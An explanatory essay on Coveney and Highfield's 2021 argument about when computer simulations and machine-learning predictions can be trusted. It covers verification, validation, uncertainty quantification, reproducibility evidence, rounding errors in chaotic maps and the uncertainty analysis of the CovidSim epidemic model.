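# Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield on when computer predictions can be trusted

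## What Coveney and Highfield argued in 2021

A computer simulation calculates what a theory implies for a particular case, such as tomorrow's rain over London or the flow of blood through a narrowed artery. Scientists use simulations when they cannot solve the equations by hand. A simulation is most valuable when nobody has run the experiment yet, which is also when a wrong answer is hardest to notice. Engineers have developed routines for deciding when to believe a computed number. Clementi and Barba (2020), in *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*, report that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee on the subject in 2001 and approved its first guide in 2006.

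In *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* (2021), Peter Coveney and Roger Highfield ask how far such routines can support trust in the rest of science, including machine learning. Coveney, a physical chemist by training, directs the Centre for Computational Science at University College London. Highfield is a science writer and the science director of the Science Museum Group, and has written popular science books with Coveney since the early 1990s. Their paper appeared in a theme issue of the Royal Society journal *Philosophical Transactions A*, which Coveney edited with the computational scientists Derek Groen and Alfons Hoekstra after an event at the Alan Turing Institute in London in January 2020. In a post for the Royal Society, Highfield summed up the issue by extending the Society's motto, *nullius in verba* ("take nobody's word for it"), to machines.

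### The three checks

Suppose an engineer wants to know how far a steel bridge sags when a lorry stops in the middle. For a simple beam resting on two supports, the sag is $\delta = FL^3/(48EI)$, where $F$ is the lorry's weight, $L$ the span, $E$ the stiffness of the steel and $I$ a number that depends on the beam's cross-section. If $E$ is 200 gigapascals and $I$ is 0.01 m⁴, a lorry weighing 240 kilonewtons (about 24 tonnes) makes a 20-metre beam sag by 20 millimetres. Real bridges have more complicated shapes, so the engineer uses a program.

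*Verification* means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly, and it doesn't involve a real bridge. The engineer runs the program on the simple beam and checks that it returns 20 millimetres. If it returns 1 millimetre, someone may have typed the square of the span instead of the cube.

*Validation* means checking that the model matches the real system well enough for its intended use. The engineer parks a real lorry on the real bridge, and the gauge reads 26 millimetres. Even if the program has no errors, the model may be wrong, perhaps because the supports sink a little under load and the equation leaves that out. Coveney and Highfield repeat the engineers' slogan that verification is solving the equations right and validation is solving the right equations. Clementi and Barba list the principles behind the American standard. One is that verification has to come first,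 because otherwise a programming error could cancel a modelling error and nobody would know. Another is that a validation holds only for one model and one use. An error of 6 millimetres may be harmless to someone deciding whether lorries can cross, but ruinous to someone fitting a pipe under the deck.

*Uncertainty quantification* means working out how much the prediction could vary, given what the engineer does not know exactly. If the lorry's weight and the beam's stiffness could each be off by 10%, the worst combinations put the sag anywhere from about 16 to about 24 millimetres. This range also makes validation more precise. A gauge reading of 23 would have been consistent with the model, but 26 is outside the range, so either the model lacks something or the engineer underestimated the uncertainty in the weight or stiffness. A proper comparison also allows for the gauge's own error.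 The three checks together are usually abbreviated as VVUQ.

Coveney and Highfield divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge or from systematic error. For example, the engineer may not know exactly how stiff the steel is, or may have a gauge that always reads a millimetre high. Testing a sample of the steel or recalibrating the gauge reduces this uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance. Because the lorry bounces and the wind gusts, ten crossings give ten slightly different sags. More crossings give a better estimate of the spread but don't reduce it. Averaging over many runs therefore helps with random error but does nothing about systematic error.

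Aleatoric error can stem from a lack of knowledge, which blurs its distinction from epistemic error. Coveney and Highfield trace much aleatoric error to chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow until two nearly identical runs end far apart. Such systems need not involve any randomness, but their outcomes look random because nobody can know the starting point exactly.

A prediction that comes through all this may be *actionable*. In *Reliability and reproducibility in computational science*, their introduction to the theme issue, Coveney, Groen and Hoekstra (2021) use the word for predictions credible enough to base important decisions on. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, add that the prediction must arrive in time and that its error bounds must be known and suitably narrow. How narrow depends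 on the decision. A forecast that the bridge will sag 16 to 24 millimetres is narrow enough to show that the lorry can cross if the safe limit is 50 millimetres, but too wide to show whether it can if the limit is 20.

### Strong theory and weak theory

Coveney and Highfield's main claim is that these checks are far easier to pass in some sciences than in others, mainly because some fields have stronger theory. In physics and chemistry, classical and quantum mechanics help researchers design experiments and evaluate the results. If a simulation creates energy from nothing, physicists can reject it without taking a measurement.

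Coveney and Highfield also say that physicists and chemists trust their equations, and so probably put less effort into VVUQ than they should. Engineers, whose mistakes can kill people, do it routinely. The theme issue's editors likewise describe uncertainty quantification as well established among engineers and applied mathematicians but relatively uncommon in physics, chemistry and the life sciences. Engineering comes out best because it has both strong theory and good checking habits.

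Prediction is harder in biology and medicine. Theories in these fields rarely apply as broadly as those in physics, and a living system can be in so many states that detailed predictions often fail. A model of one patient may have to combine processes of very different sizes and speeds, from molecules to whole organs, each with its own theory. However, Coveney and Highfield note that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) is spreading quickly in these fields as models come into clinical use.

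In these fields, and even more in the social sciences and humanities, Coveney and Highfield think computers can create an "illusion of objectivity". Where theory is weak, they argue, a researcher has many choices about which data to collect and which statistical test to run, and little to show that a choice was wrong. People deceive themselves easily, and striking one-off findings help academic careers. Anyone who tries enough combinations will find a pattern that looks significant. A hundred unrelated quantities make 4,950 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 250 will look connected by chance alone. Searching for such patterns without a hypothesis is called *data dredging*, and inventing the hypothesis afterwards is called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". The computer then produces a number that doesn't show the choices behind it. Coveney and Highfield make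 a similar criticism of machine learning that does without theory.

Coveney and Highfield argue for their ranking of fields from general considerations and do not measure it in the paper. Even strong theory does not guarantee a good computation. They warn that rounding in digital arithmetic can spoil simulations of chaotic systems whose equations are beyond dispute.

### Reproducibility

Coveney and Highfield call a finding reproducible if other people can repeat it. For a computer model, this means that any independent and sceptical investigator should be able to use the original code and data to reach the same conclusions, within error bars. The error bars matter even when the code and data are identical. Clementi and Barba point out that a program running on many processors at once can give slightly different numbers each time because of the way computers round.

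Coveney and Highfield call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. If only one group can obtain a result, it might be an accident or a mistake, and nobody else can tell. But a wrong program can give the same wrong answer every time. Everyone who runs the bridge program with the squared span will get 1 millimetre. Their own reason for calling reproducibility insufficient is more philosophical. A single finding cannot settle whether a theory is true, and in Karl Popper's view of science no theory is ever accepted more than provisionally.

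Their main evidence from computing is a study that began with an unsuccessful request for somebody else's code. In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) report that researchers who had published a security paper did not supply their program, and that the university then asked for $2,263.66 to search for and release the relevant emails. Collberg and Proebsting then examined 601 papers, most of them from 2012, from eight conferences and five journals. They excluded papers that had no code behind them, needed special hardware or shared authors with others in the sample, which left 402. Student assistants looked for the code online and emailed the authors if they could not find it. One assistant then had 30 minutes to build the program, which means turning the source code into something that runs. If that failed, another assistant tried with no time limit.

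The assistants obtained and built the code within half an hour for 32.3% of the papers. The figure rose to 48.3% with unlimited time, and to 54.0% after adding programs that the assistants could not build but whose authors said would build with reasonable effort. Coveney and Highfield report that a third built within half an hour and "just under half" with significant extra effort, which reads as though about four-fifths succeeded. But the extra effort added only 16 percentage points, and the assistants failed with slightly more than half of the papers. Coveney and Highfield also write that it was impossible to verify the published findings of the remainder, but Collberg and Proebsting did not try to verify any paper's findings and tested only whether code existed and would build.

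The assistants may have caused some of the failures themselves. A re-check of the study's first version, Brown University's *Examining "Reproducibility in Computer Science"*, lists 34 programs that the original team had reported as not building but that did build, and none wrongly reported as building. But building a program is a weaker test than reproducing its results. In the same theme issue, Krafczyk and colleagues tried to recreate the results of more than 300 computational studies. Coveney and colleagues report that the team could not fully reproduce any of them within the time limits it had set.

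Clementi and Barba's own work illustrates such failures. They simulated how tiny silicon carbide structures respond to infrared light and compared the results with two earlier simulations by other groups. Their results agreed with the first despite differences in method. Only some of the resonances matched in the second comparison, and Clementi and Barba could not explain why, because they had almost no information about how the original simulations were run.

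The other well-known figure comes from a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 scientists, more than 70% of whom had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. More than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. The question was whether they had ever failed, so the figures don't measure how often attempts fail. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *reproducibility of science*, 52% of the respondents saw a "significant crisis", yet 73% thought that at least half of the papers in their field would hold up, and fewer than 31% took a failed reproduction to mean that the original result was wrong. The respondents were *Nature* readers, 906 of them in biology or medicine.

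This evidence doesn't test the claim about theory very directly. The study of computing papers found missing code, lost disks and departed students, which have little to do with the strength of a field's theory, and the *Nature* survey was about experiments. Coveney and Highfield also cite a more relevant review of 49 prominent medical studies from 1990 to 2003. Later work replicated 44% of the results, contradicted 16% and found weaker effects for another 16%, while the rest went largely unchallenged. They add that psychology has a poor record and cognitive neuroscience a worse one. This fits their ranking, but these are also mostly findings from experiments and trials, not computed predictions.

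### Remedies and outlook

Several of the paper's remedies guard against self-deception. In *preregistration*, researchers put their methods and statistical plan on record before they collect any data, which makes data dredging much harder. In *blind analysis*, a computer shifts the data by a secret amount and reveals the shift only after everyone has agreed on the analysis, so nobody can steer towards the answer they want. Coveney and Highfield also want researchers to put code and data in public repositories; in a survey of 400 algorithms from papers at leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016, only 6% came with shared code. They mention CASCAD, a French laboratory that certifies whether results are reproducible. For machine learning, they suggest checklists and *model cards*, documents that describe a trained model's purpose and how well it performed under various conditions and for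 different groups of people.

Collberg and Proebsting are more pessimistic about sharing. They think it is unrealistic to expect everyone to hand over code, and propose instead that each paper carry a "sharing contract" stating what its authors will make available and for how long. They say the root of the problem is sociological, because researchers get little professional recognition for checking other people's work.

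Open code helps outsiders with verification, and a model card helps with validation because it specifies a model's intended use. For uncertainty quantification, Coveney and Highfield point to the VECMA toolkit, free software from a European project that Coveney led. Researchers have used it, for example, to show how uncertain the death forecasts of the pandemic model CovidSim were. But openness can't supply a missing theory, so Coveney and Highfield want funders to move money from "blind" big-data projects to mechanistic models, which represent known or supposed causes. When machine learning finds a correlation, researchers can use such a model to test whether one thing causes the other.

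In the short term, Coveney and Highfield expect better data and routine VVUQ to make simulations more reproducible, but they think models of really complex systems will probably stay uncertain because there is too little data to validate them. In the medium term, they say AI may improve the design and analysis of experiments, but that this will "always" need people to devise the hypotheses. The paper offers little argument for such a strong claim. In the long term, they expect scientists to return to analogue computers, which represent quantities continuously instead of as strings of digits.

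### Before and after 2021

The paper comes midway through a decade of writing on the same theme. In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) attacked the idea that data analysis could replace conventional scientific methods, mainly with biology and medicine in mind. Succi and Coveney (2019) were more conciliatory in *Big data*, and saw a promising partnership between data and theory once people dropped the most extravagant claims. The July 2020 preprint of *When We Can Trust Computers* made stronger claims about the errors of digital arithmetic than the 2021 version. In October 2020, Coveney and Highfield devoted a separate article, *From digital hype to analogue reality*, to the analogue argument. They also warned there that machine learning is likely to give unreliable answers when its users ignore the laws of nature. Their book *Virtual You*, on digital twins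 in medicine, came out in 2023.

By January 2026 Coveney and Highfield had turned their criticism from big data to large language models and AI agents. In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* (Coveney and Highfield, 2026), they object that such systems can depend on trillions of parameters with no physical meaning and lack uncertainty quantification. They propose instead "Big AI", which combines machine learning with the rigour of theory. In October 2026 Coveney and the applied mathematician Wouter Edeling published a method for estimating some of the missing uncertainties. They still hold that a neural network's parameters have no physical meaning, but argue that one can estimate the uncertainty of its predictions.

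## How a simulation is checked, with two worked cases

### Verification on the Bernoulli map

Programmers verify a program by running it on a problem whose equations have a known exact solution, as the engineer did with the simple beam. Any disagreement with that solution must come from the program or from the computer's arithmetic. By contrast, if a weather program forecasts 12 millimetres of rain and 15 fall, the cause could be a coding error, but it could also be a process missing from the model or a bad initial measurement.

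Chaotic systems make this harder. Rounding errors grow in them like any other tiny difference, so scientists predict averages instead of exact paths, such as the average drag on an aircraft. They hope that rounding does not push these averages in any particular direction. To test that hope, they need a chaotic system with averages that mathematicians can work out exactly. One of the simplest is the *Bernoulli map*, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part:

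$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n \bmod 1$$

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in decimal. A computer that keeps four binary digits and starts at 11/16 produces this sequence:

| Step | Value | In binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 | 0.1011 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.1100 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.1000 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0000 |

Every step is exact, because neither doubling nor dropping the whole part requires rounding. But each step removes a digit, and the computer fills the gap with a zero. After four steps no digits remain and the value stays at 0. For almost every real number between 0 and 1, the binary digits never end or repeat, so the true path never settles. In the long run it visits all parts of the range equally and averages 1/2. The computer's long-run average is 0, an error that a programmer would miss by checking only the individual steps.

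More digits only delay the collapse. Single-precision numbers, which take up 32 bits, store 23 binary digits and typically last about 23 steps. Double-precision numbers store 52 and last about 52. Shujun Li described the failure in *When Chaos Meets Computers* (2004), but it could be mistaken for a peculiarity of doubling numbers on a binary computer.

Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, tried other multipliers. For each one, they compared the exact long-run averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on up to $x^{100}$ with the best that single precision could achieve. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, about a billion of them between 0 and 1 in single precision, so every run must eventually return to a value it has already visited and then repeat itself. The team found every repeating cycle and weighted each one by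 the share of starting points that led into it. This gave the averages that infinitely many runs of infinite length would produce.

Other even multipliers failed as badly as 2. Odd multipliers gave small errors, but these were still about a hundred times larger than rounding alone would explain. For fractional multipliers, the largest error was about 2.5% with 5/4, 7.5% with 3/2 and 14% with 4/3. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Coveney and Highfield put the errors at "up to 20 per cent", but the 2019 study reports none above 14%.

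Boghosian and colleagues traced the errors to short cycles. With a multiplier of 3/2, the true map has cycles of every length from three steps upwards, but the single-precision version has only ten cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps. A run therefore ends up averaging over at most 11,050 points, which need not be typical of the whole range. Across the multipliers they tried, errors tended to be larger when the longest cycle was shorter.

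They also argued that higher precision would not fix the problem. A computer can store only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, however many digits it keeps. It cannot reproduce even the simple cycle from 1/3 to 2/3 and back, because neither number has a finite binary form. In the Physics World report *Computational 'pathology' could hamper climate and fusion simulations*, Coveney said that "even quadruple precision wouldn't make any difference". But the team had inferred this from the single-precision cycles and had not run the fractional multipliers at higher precision.

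### From a one-line map to the weather

Boghosian and his co-authors expected the same errors in turbulence and molecular simulations. They admitted that real turbulence is far more complicated than their map, but thought a more complex system would probably behave even worse. Coveney and Highfield extended the warning to weather, climate, chemical reactions and fusion. They said nobody had noticed the errors because these simulations have no exact solutions to compare with and never match measurements perfectly anyway. They added that machine-learning systems trained on such simulations would pick up the errors.

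For this reason, they expected a return to analogue computers, which they said seemed "guaranteed to succeed". Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that the same flaw would affect a machine counting in threes and a quantum computer that still used floating-point numbers, digital computers' standard format for fractions. Li called the work "interesting but not surprising" in Physics World.

Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023) ran the missing test in *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, and the result contradicted Coveney's earlier claim. For every multiplier they tried from 1 up to but not including 2, results improved as precision rose from 16 to 32 to 64 bits, and at 64 bits the simulated distribution closely matched the exact one. They concluded that only even multipliers, including 2, fail at every precision. These cases are very unusual, because the computer makes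 no rounding errors after the starting value. In one experimental number format, which does round when it drops the whole part, even the doubling map no longer collapsed.

Rounding can therefore help, and *stochastic rounding* uses this deliberately. The computer chooses at random between the two available numbers on either side of a value, favouring the closer one, instead of always taking the closer one. If those numbers are 0.25 and 0.5, then 0.3 has an 80% chance of becoming 0.25 and a 20% chance of becoming 0.5. The result is right on average, and the randomness moves a run out of any cycle it has entered. Klöwer and colleagues found that 32 bits with stochastic rounding did about as well as 64. With 16 bits, stochastic rounding made the results worse, because a run could reach exactly 0 by chance and then stay there.

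A weather model may have millions of variables, and its state repeats only when every variable returns to its earlier value at once. The team measured how much this helps by simulating the Lorenz 1996 system, a simple model of the atmosphere in which variables arranged in a ring influence their neighbours. With 16-bit numbers, the longest cycle they found had 6,756 steps for four variables, 294,995 for five and about 33 billion for nine. If the growth continues, a model with a million variables would take more than $10^{100{,}000}$ steps to repeat. The team also found almost no difference between the statistics from 16-bit and 64-bit runs, and adding variables improved the results much more than adding digits did.

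This is good evidence against the idea that complex systems must behave worse than the Bernoulli map, but it isn't conclusive. Going from nine variables to a million is a huge extrapolation, and the authors warn that cycles may grow more slowly in other systems. The Lorenz system has no exact solution, so they had to compare their runs with a larger 64-bit simulation. If all digital simulations shared some error, this comparison would not reveal it.

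Other evidence supports this. In *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision*, Paxton, Chantry and colleagues (2021) simulated an older Lorenz system with only three variables. With ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the simulation soon got stuck repeating a cycle, but with stochastic rounding it closely followed the 64-bit results. In their 2020 article on analogue computing, Coveney and Highfield report that in Coveney's own field, sets of about 50 molecular simulations can predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, in agreement with experiments. These systems are chaotic and the simulations run on digital computers, so any rounding error there is apparently small enough to tolerate.

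Coveney has since made a narrower argument in *Sharkovskii's theorem and the limits of digital computers* (2024), based on a theorem about the cycles of continuous maps. The theorem implies that if such a map has a cycle of three steps, it has cycles of every other length too. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so it cannot reproduce all these cycles. Coveney concludes that no finite representation can capture every property of a chaotic system, and that precision limits accuracy. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the error in any particular average, which a forecaster needs to know.

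In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) measured such errors directly. They simulated four chaotic maps at precisions from 1 to 24 binary digits, following every possible starting value. Single-precision numbers have 24 digits, counting an implied leading digit. When two values round to the same next value, they never separate again, so the set of values a run can reach keeps shrinking. For the logistic map, $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$, fewer than a million of the original billion values were reachable after 100 steps at 24 digits. At 11 digits, the precision of 16-bit numbers, 125 remained.

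Longer runs could therefore give worse answers. In one test of the logistic map at 24 digits, the averaged distribution was most accurate after 95 steps, and its error eventually became about two hundred times larger. Ah-Weng and Coveney take this as a reason to average many short runs instead of a few long ones. They also found that using more digits usually helped, but not always. The logistic map's eventual error was about six times larger at 24 digits than at 23.

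These results matter more as hardware changes, because chips designed for AI favour low precision. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that one recent change of Nvidia server cut double-precision speed by about 97% while raising 4-bit speed by half. They acknowledge that reduced precision has worked well in weather and climate research, perhaps because those models have so many variables. A practical way to test a simulation is to repeat it at a different precision and with different run lengths and see whether the averages change.

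The case for analogue computers looks weaker than it did in 2020. An analogue machine has no fixed list of allowed values, so it can't fall into these cycles. But its components are noisy, and someone would have to show that the noise distorts the averages less than rounding does. Stochastic rounding already gives digital machines some of the same benefit by adding noise on purpose.

### Measuring the uncertainty in CovidSim

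Nobody has an exact solution for an epidemic, so researchers have to compare the model's predictions with real events. That comparison means little unless they first know how much the predictions could vary. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021, with Coveney as senior author) reports both steps for CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that helped move British policy towards suppressing Covid-19 in March 2020.

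CovidSim simulates individual people who meet in households, schools, universities, workplaces and the wider community. Imperial had adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza and published its forecasts in a paper known as Report 9. Coveney's team reproduced those results exactly with the original code, but only on one company's cloud service. The same code gave different results on a Linux machine. The team did the rest of its work on the newer, public version.

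That version had 940 input parameters. Many had no effect on Covid-19 forecasts. Those for vaccination, for example, had none because no vaccine existed yet. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to vary in exploratory tests. Some described the disease, some the measures against it, and some where people live and meet. The researchers gave each input a range based on data or expert opinion, and treated every value in the range as equally likely. CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked, says in *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* that the changes were up to 20%.

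Trying every combination of input values was impossible. With three values for each input, two inputs need 9 runs, ten need 59,049, and 60 need about $4 \times 10^{28}$. This exponential growth is called the *curse of dimensionality*, and it makes the standard method impractical beyond about ten inputs.

The team got round it by assuming that only a few inputs matter much. Their method starts with a single value for every input. It then makes a few extra runs, varying one input at a time, and compares the results with the predictions of a simple formula fitted to the earlier runs. The input with the largest gap between result and prediction gets more values, and the process repeats. Inputs that make little difference keep a single value. Edeling and Coveney's later method for neural networks relies on the similar idea that a few directions account for most of the variation.

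The exploratory tests picked out 19 of the 60 inputs. Testing every combination of these at three values each would have taken more than a billion runs, but the adaptive method needed about 3,000 for each scenario. However, the method examines a combination of inputs only after it has selected each of them separately, so it could miss two inputs that matter only together.

A *sensitivity analysis* then shows how much of the variation in a prediction comes from each input. The usual measure is the *Sobol index*, the share of the output's variance that one input produces on its own:

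$$S_i = \frac{V[q_i]}{V[q]}$$

Here $V[q]$ is the total variance of the prediction $q$, and $V[q_i]$ is the part due to input $i$. In the bridge example, suppose the lorry's weight could be off by 10% and the steel's stiffness by 5%. Variance grows with the square of the error, so the weight accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the sag and the stiffness for one-fifth. The engineer should therefore weigh the lorry before testing the steel, because the weight contributes more of the uncertainty.

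In CovidSim, three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered most at the very start
- how far social distancing reduced contacts outside the home, school and workplace
- the delay before people with symptoms isolated

Two of these three describe how people respond to the epidemic, and better laboratory data on the virus would not have pinned them down.

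Edeling and colleagues also asked whether the model enlarged the uncertainty in its inputs. They divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, to put them all on the same scale, and compared the average for the outputs with the average for the inputs. In the first scenario, a spread of about 20% in the inputs became about 61% in the predicted deaths, roughly three times as much. In the second scenario, the spread doubled. The paper's summary gives the threefold figure as "300%".

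### Comparing the forecasts with real deaths

Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. The distancing and closures began when the weekly number of new intensive-care cases passed a threshold and stopped when it fell below a lower one. In the first scenario, the thresholds were 60 and 15, and each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average. Report 9 had forecast 8,700 deaths for this scenario, and a newer version of the code gave 9,500. When the team let the inputs vary, the mean number of deaths was almost twice as high, and there was a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as in Report 9.

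The equations were the same in every run. A likely reason for the higher mean is that epidemics grow by multiplication. An outbreak that doubles every week is eight times larger after three weeks. If the weekly factor is equally likely to be one, two or three, the average outcome is twelve times larger, because the worst case raises the average more than the best case lowers it. In a lopsided distribution like this one, a few very bad outcomes pull the average above the most likely value, so the University of Amsterdam (2020) was wrong to describe the average of such a range as the most probable outcome.

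In the second scenario, with a faster-spreading virus and much higher thresholds, the single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other reasonable inputs, the same model could reach that number in less than 200 days. A minister planning from the single run alone would not know that hospitals might have only a third of the time to prepare.

Even with the wider range, the first scenario clearly predicted too few deaths in the UK. The second came closer, but most of the real figures still fell outside its range. In both, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, which suggests that the real one had started earlier than Report 9 assumed. As with the bridge gauge, either the model lacked something or the stated uncertainty was too small.

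The failure applies to the model's use in forecasting deaths. Report 9 had not claimed to forecast the exact death toll of the following months. Its main message was that Britain needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A model can get the number of deaths wrong and still rank policies correctly. Edeling and colleagues did not test how the model ranked policies, so their study neither supports nor undermines that advice.

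The study also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The input ranges were a matter of judgment, and the authors say that a limit they set at 20% could just as well have been 15%. This choice matters less for the amplification figure, which compares the spread of the outputs with the spread of the inputs, but a different choice would change the forecast range. The team also varied the inputs independently, although in reality some may rise and fall together.

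Errors in the model's structure are harder to deal with. If CovidSim lacks some process that affects how the disease spreads, changing its 940 parameters may not reveal the omission. All the published ranges assume that the equations are right and that the government follows the chosen scenario. The researchers couldn't tell from the death figures alone how much of the mismatch came from each assumption. When they took the intensive-care thresholds from real data, the results were similar.

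They suggest building a fast approximation of CovidSim and using observed deaths to narrow the range of plausible inputs, then repeating this for several scenarios. This should bring the forecasts closer to the data, but once researchers have tuned the model to one set of death data, they need a different set to validate it.

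## Whether machine-learning predictions can pass the same checks

Each of CovidSim's 940 parameters stood for something in the world, whereas a neural network may have billions of parameters that don't. Most of them are *weights*, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. Training software adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A network trained on thousands of measured bridges might predict sag very well, but no single weight would represent the stiffness of the steel.

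Programmers can still verify such a system by checking that the software does its sums correctly. But in the bridge program, correct sums meant that the answer followed from an accepted equation, and a network has no such equation. Coveney and Highfield also point out that training starts from random numbers, so two people who train the same network on the same data can get different predictions. Most of their objections concern validation and uncertainty quantification.

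### Chance patterns in large datasets

In 2021 Coveney and Highfield wrote that too much data can be worse than none, because false correlations multiply much faster than true ones. In 2026 they based this claim on Calude and Longo's proof, in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), that any large enough dataset must contain regular patterns, even if it came from tossing coins.

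Suppose someone tosses a coin eight times, writes 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and gets 01100110. No three equal digits in this string are evenly spaced, but a ninth toss must produce three that are. A 0 would be evenly spaced with the zeros in positions 1 and 5, and a 1 with the ones in positions 3 and 6. All 512 possible strings of nine tosses contain such a pattern. An analyst who found one in real data might mistake it for a cycle.

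Calude and Longo also showed that most long strings are random, meaning that no program can compress them much. A string of 2,048 binary digits picked at random has less than one chance in $10^{82}$ of being compressible by 13.6%. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) treat this kind of figure as the ratio of true to false correlations in a dataset. That goes beyond the proof, because Calude and Longo counted all possible strings, and people don't collect data by picking strings at random. Ordinary English text, for example, compresses to well under half its size.

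This objection concerns validation, which is also the remedy, because chance patterns rarely recur in fresh data. Of the 250 or so chance connections among a hundred unrelated quantities, about 12 would pass the same test on a second dataset, and on average fewer than one of those would pass on a third. Calude and Longo conclude only that data mining can enrich the scientific method but not replace it. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that language models have so far kept improving as their training data grew. The proof is a good reason to distrust a pattern that nobody has tested on new data, but not to expect a tested model to get worse with more data.

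### Bell curves, unfamiliar data and weights without meaning

Coveney and Highfield also object that machine learning often assumes the world is smoother and has fewer extremes than it does. Many methods assume that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output, but in a chaotic system it can make a large one. Many also assume that errors follow a bell curve, on which a value more than five standard deviations from the average should turn up less than once in a million. In turbulent fluids, as Coveney and Succi note, particle motions can reach 50 standard deviations. A model that wrongly assumes a bell curve will therefore have error bars too narrow, which is a failure of uncertainty quantification.

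It is less clear how far this applies to modern AI. Coveney and Highfield concede that deep learning often avoids explicit assumptions of this kind, but say that it still relies on bell curves, for example in image generators that start from bell-curve noise. The finished images, however, don't follow a bell curve. A language model gives a separate probability to each possible next word and needs no bell curve either. In the same article, Coveney and Highfield complain that language models turn bell-curve inputs into outputs with *too many* extreme values. Both problems can occur, but in different systems, and someone would have to show which one affects a given prediction.

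Coveney and Highfield's objection about unfamiliar data is stronger. An input is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the data on which a model was trained or tested, and they write that an AI system's "reliability collapses" on such inputs. For example, face-recognition systems trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces have worked badly for people with darker skin. This limits what validation can establish, because developers usually test a model on data held back from the same source as the training data, and the test data share that source's peculiarities.

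Sun and colleagues tested the problem directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), which Coveney and Highfield cite. A weather model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast such storms properly. But when they removed the strongest cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could apply some of what it had learned from other basins. Whether a case is unfamiliar to a model therefore depends on what the model has learned, which nobody can determine from a list of its training data.

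Mechanistic models fail outside their range too. The beam formula stops working once a load is heavy enough to bend the steel permanently. Engineers know from theory roughly where that happens, so they know when to stop trusting the formula, whereas a network has no such warning unless someone builds one.

Coveney and Highfield's remaining objection is that weights have no physical meaning, so if a few of them cause most of the uncertainty in a network, nobody knows how to adjust them to reduce it. By contrast, when Edeling and colleagues found that the delay before infectiousness mattered a great deal in CovidSim, epidemiologists knew what to measure. The objection is true of single weights, but developers have other options, such as collecting more examples of the cases where the network does worst.

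They add, in line with their worries about digital arithmetic, that a network can have more weights than there are single-precision numbers, so many weights must share a value and are therefore redundant. But sharing a value doesn't make weights redundant, because they still connect different parts of the network, just as two identical beams can hold up different parts of a bridge.

### Whether a prediction needs a mechanism

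In 2026 Coveney and Highfield wrote that AI predictions will become actionable "if and only if" they pass VVUQ. None of the three checks requires anyone to know why a prediction is right. But in 2021 the two had asked for more in medicine. They thought regulators were unlikely ever to accept "blind" machine learning as a basis for giving drugs to patients, and said the American and European agencies would need a mechanism to explain when a drug works and when it fails.

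In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft advice for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, after receiving more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016. The draft tells a company to define the exact question its model will answer and then judge the risk, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the agency's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high, so the company has to provide more evidence. In another example, software checks how full vials are, but the risk is only medium because staff also measure a sample from every batch.

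The evidence that the FDA wants closely matches the three checks:

- **Verification:** the company should describe how it made sure that the code is free of errors.
- **Validation:** it should test the model on independent data, for example from a different clinical trial.
- **Uncertainty quantification:** it should give confidence intervals for the model's performance and describe how it estimated the uncertainty of the predictions.

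The agency took part of its framework from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for physics-based models. It asks how the developers built the model and why they chose that approach, but does not ask for a biological mechanism.

The advice would not be binding even when final, and the US health department's website still listed the FDA document as a draft in July 2026. The advice also doesn't cover drug discovery, and companies still have to test their drugs in people. So Coveney and Highfield may be right that no regulator will approve a drug on a model's prediction alone. But the obstacle would be missing evidence about patients, since regulators already approve drugs when nobody can fully explain how they work. American rules require a statement on the label when a drug's mechanism is unknown.

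Researchers have tested AI in breast screening by its results, without having to explain how the network recognises a tumour. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using the AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

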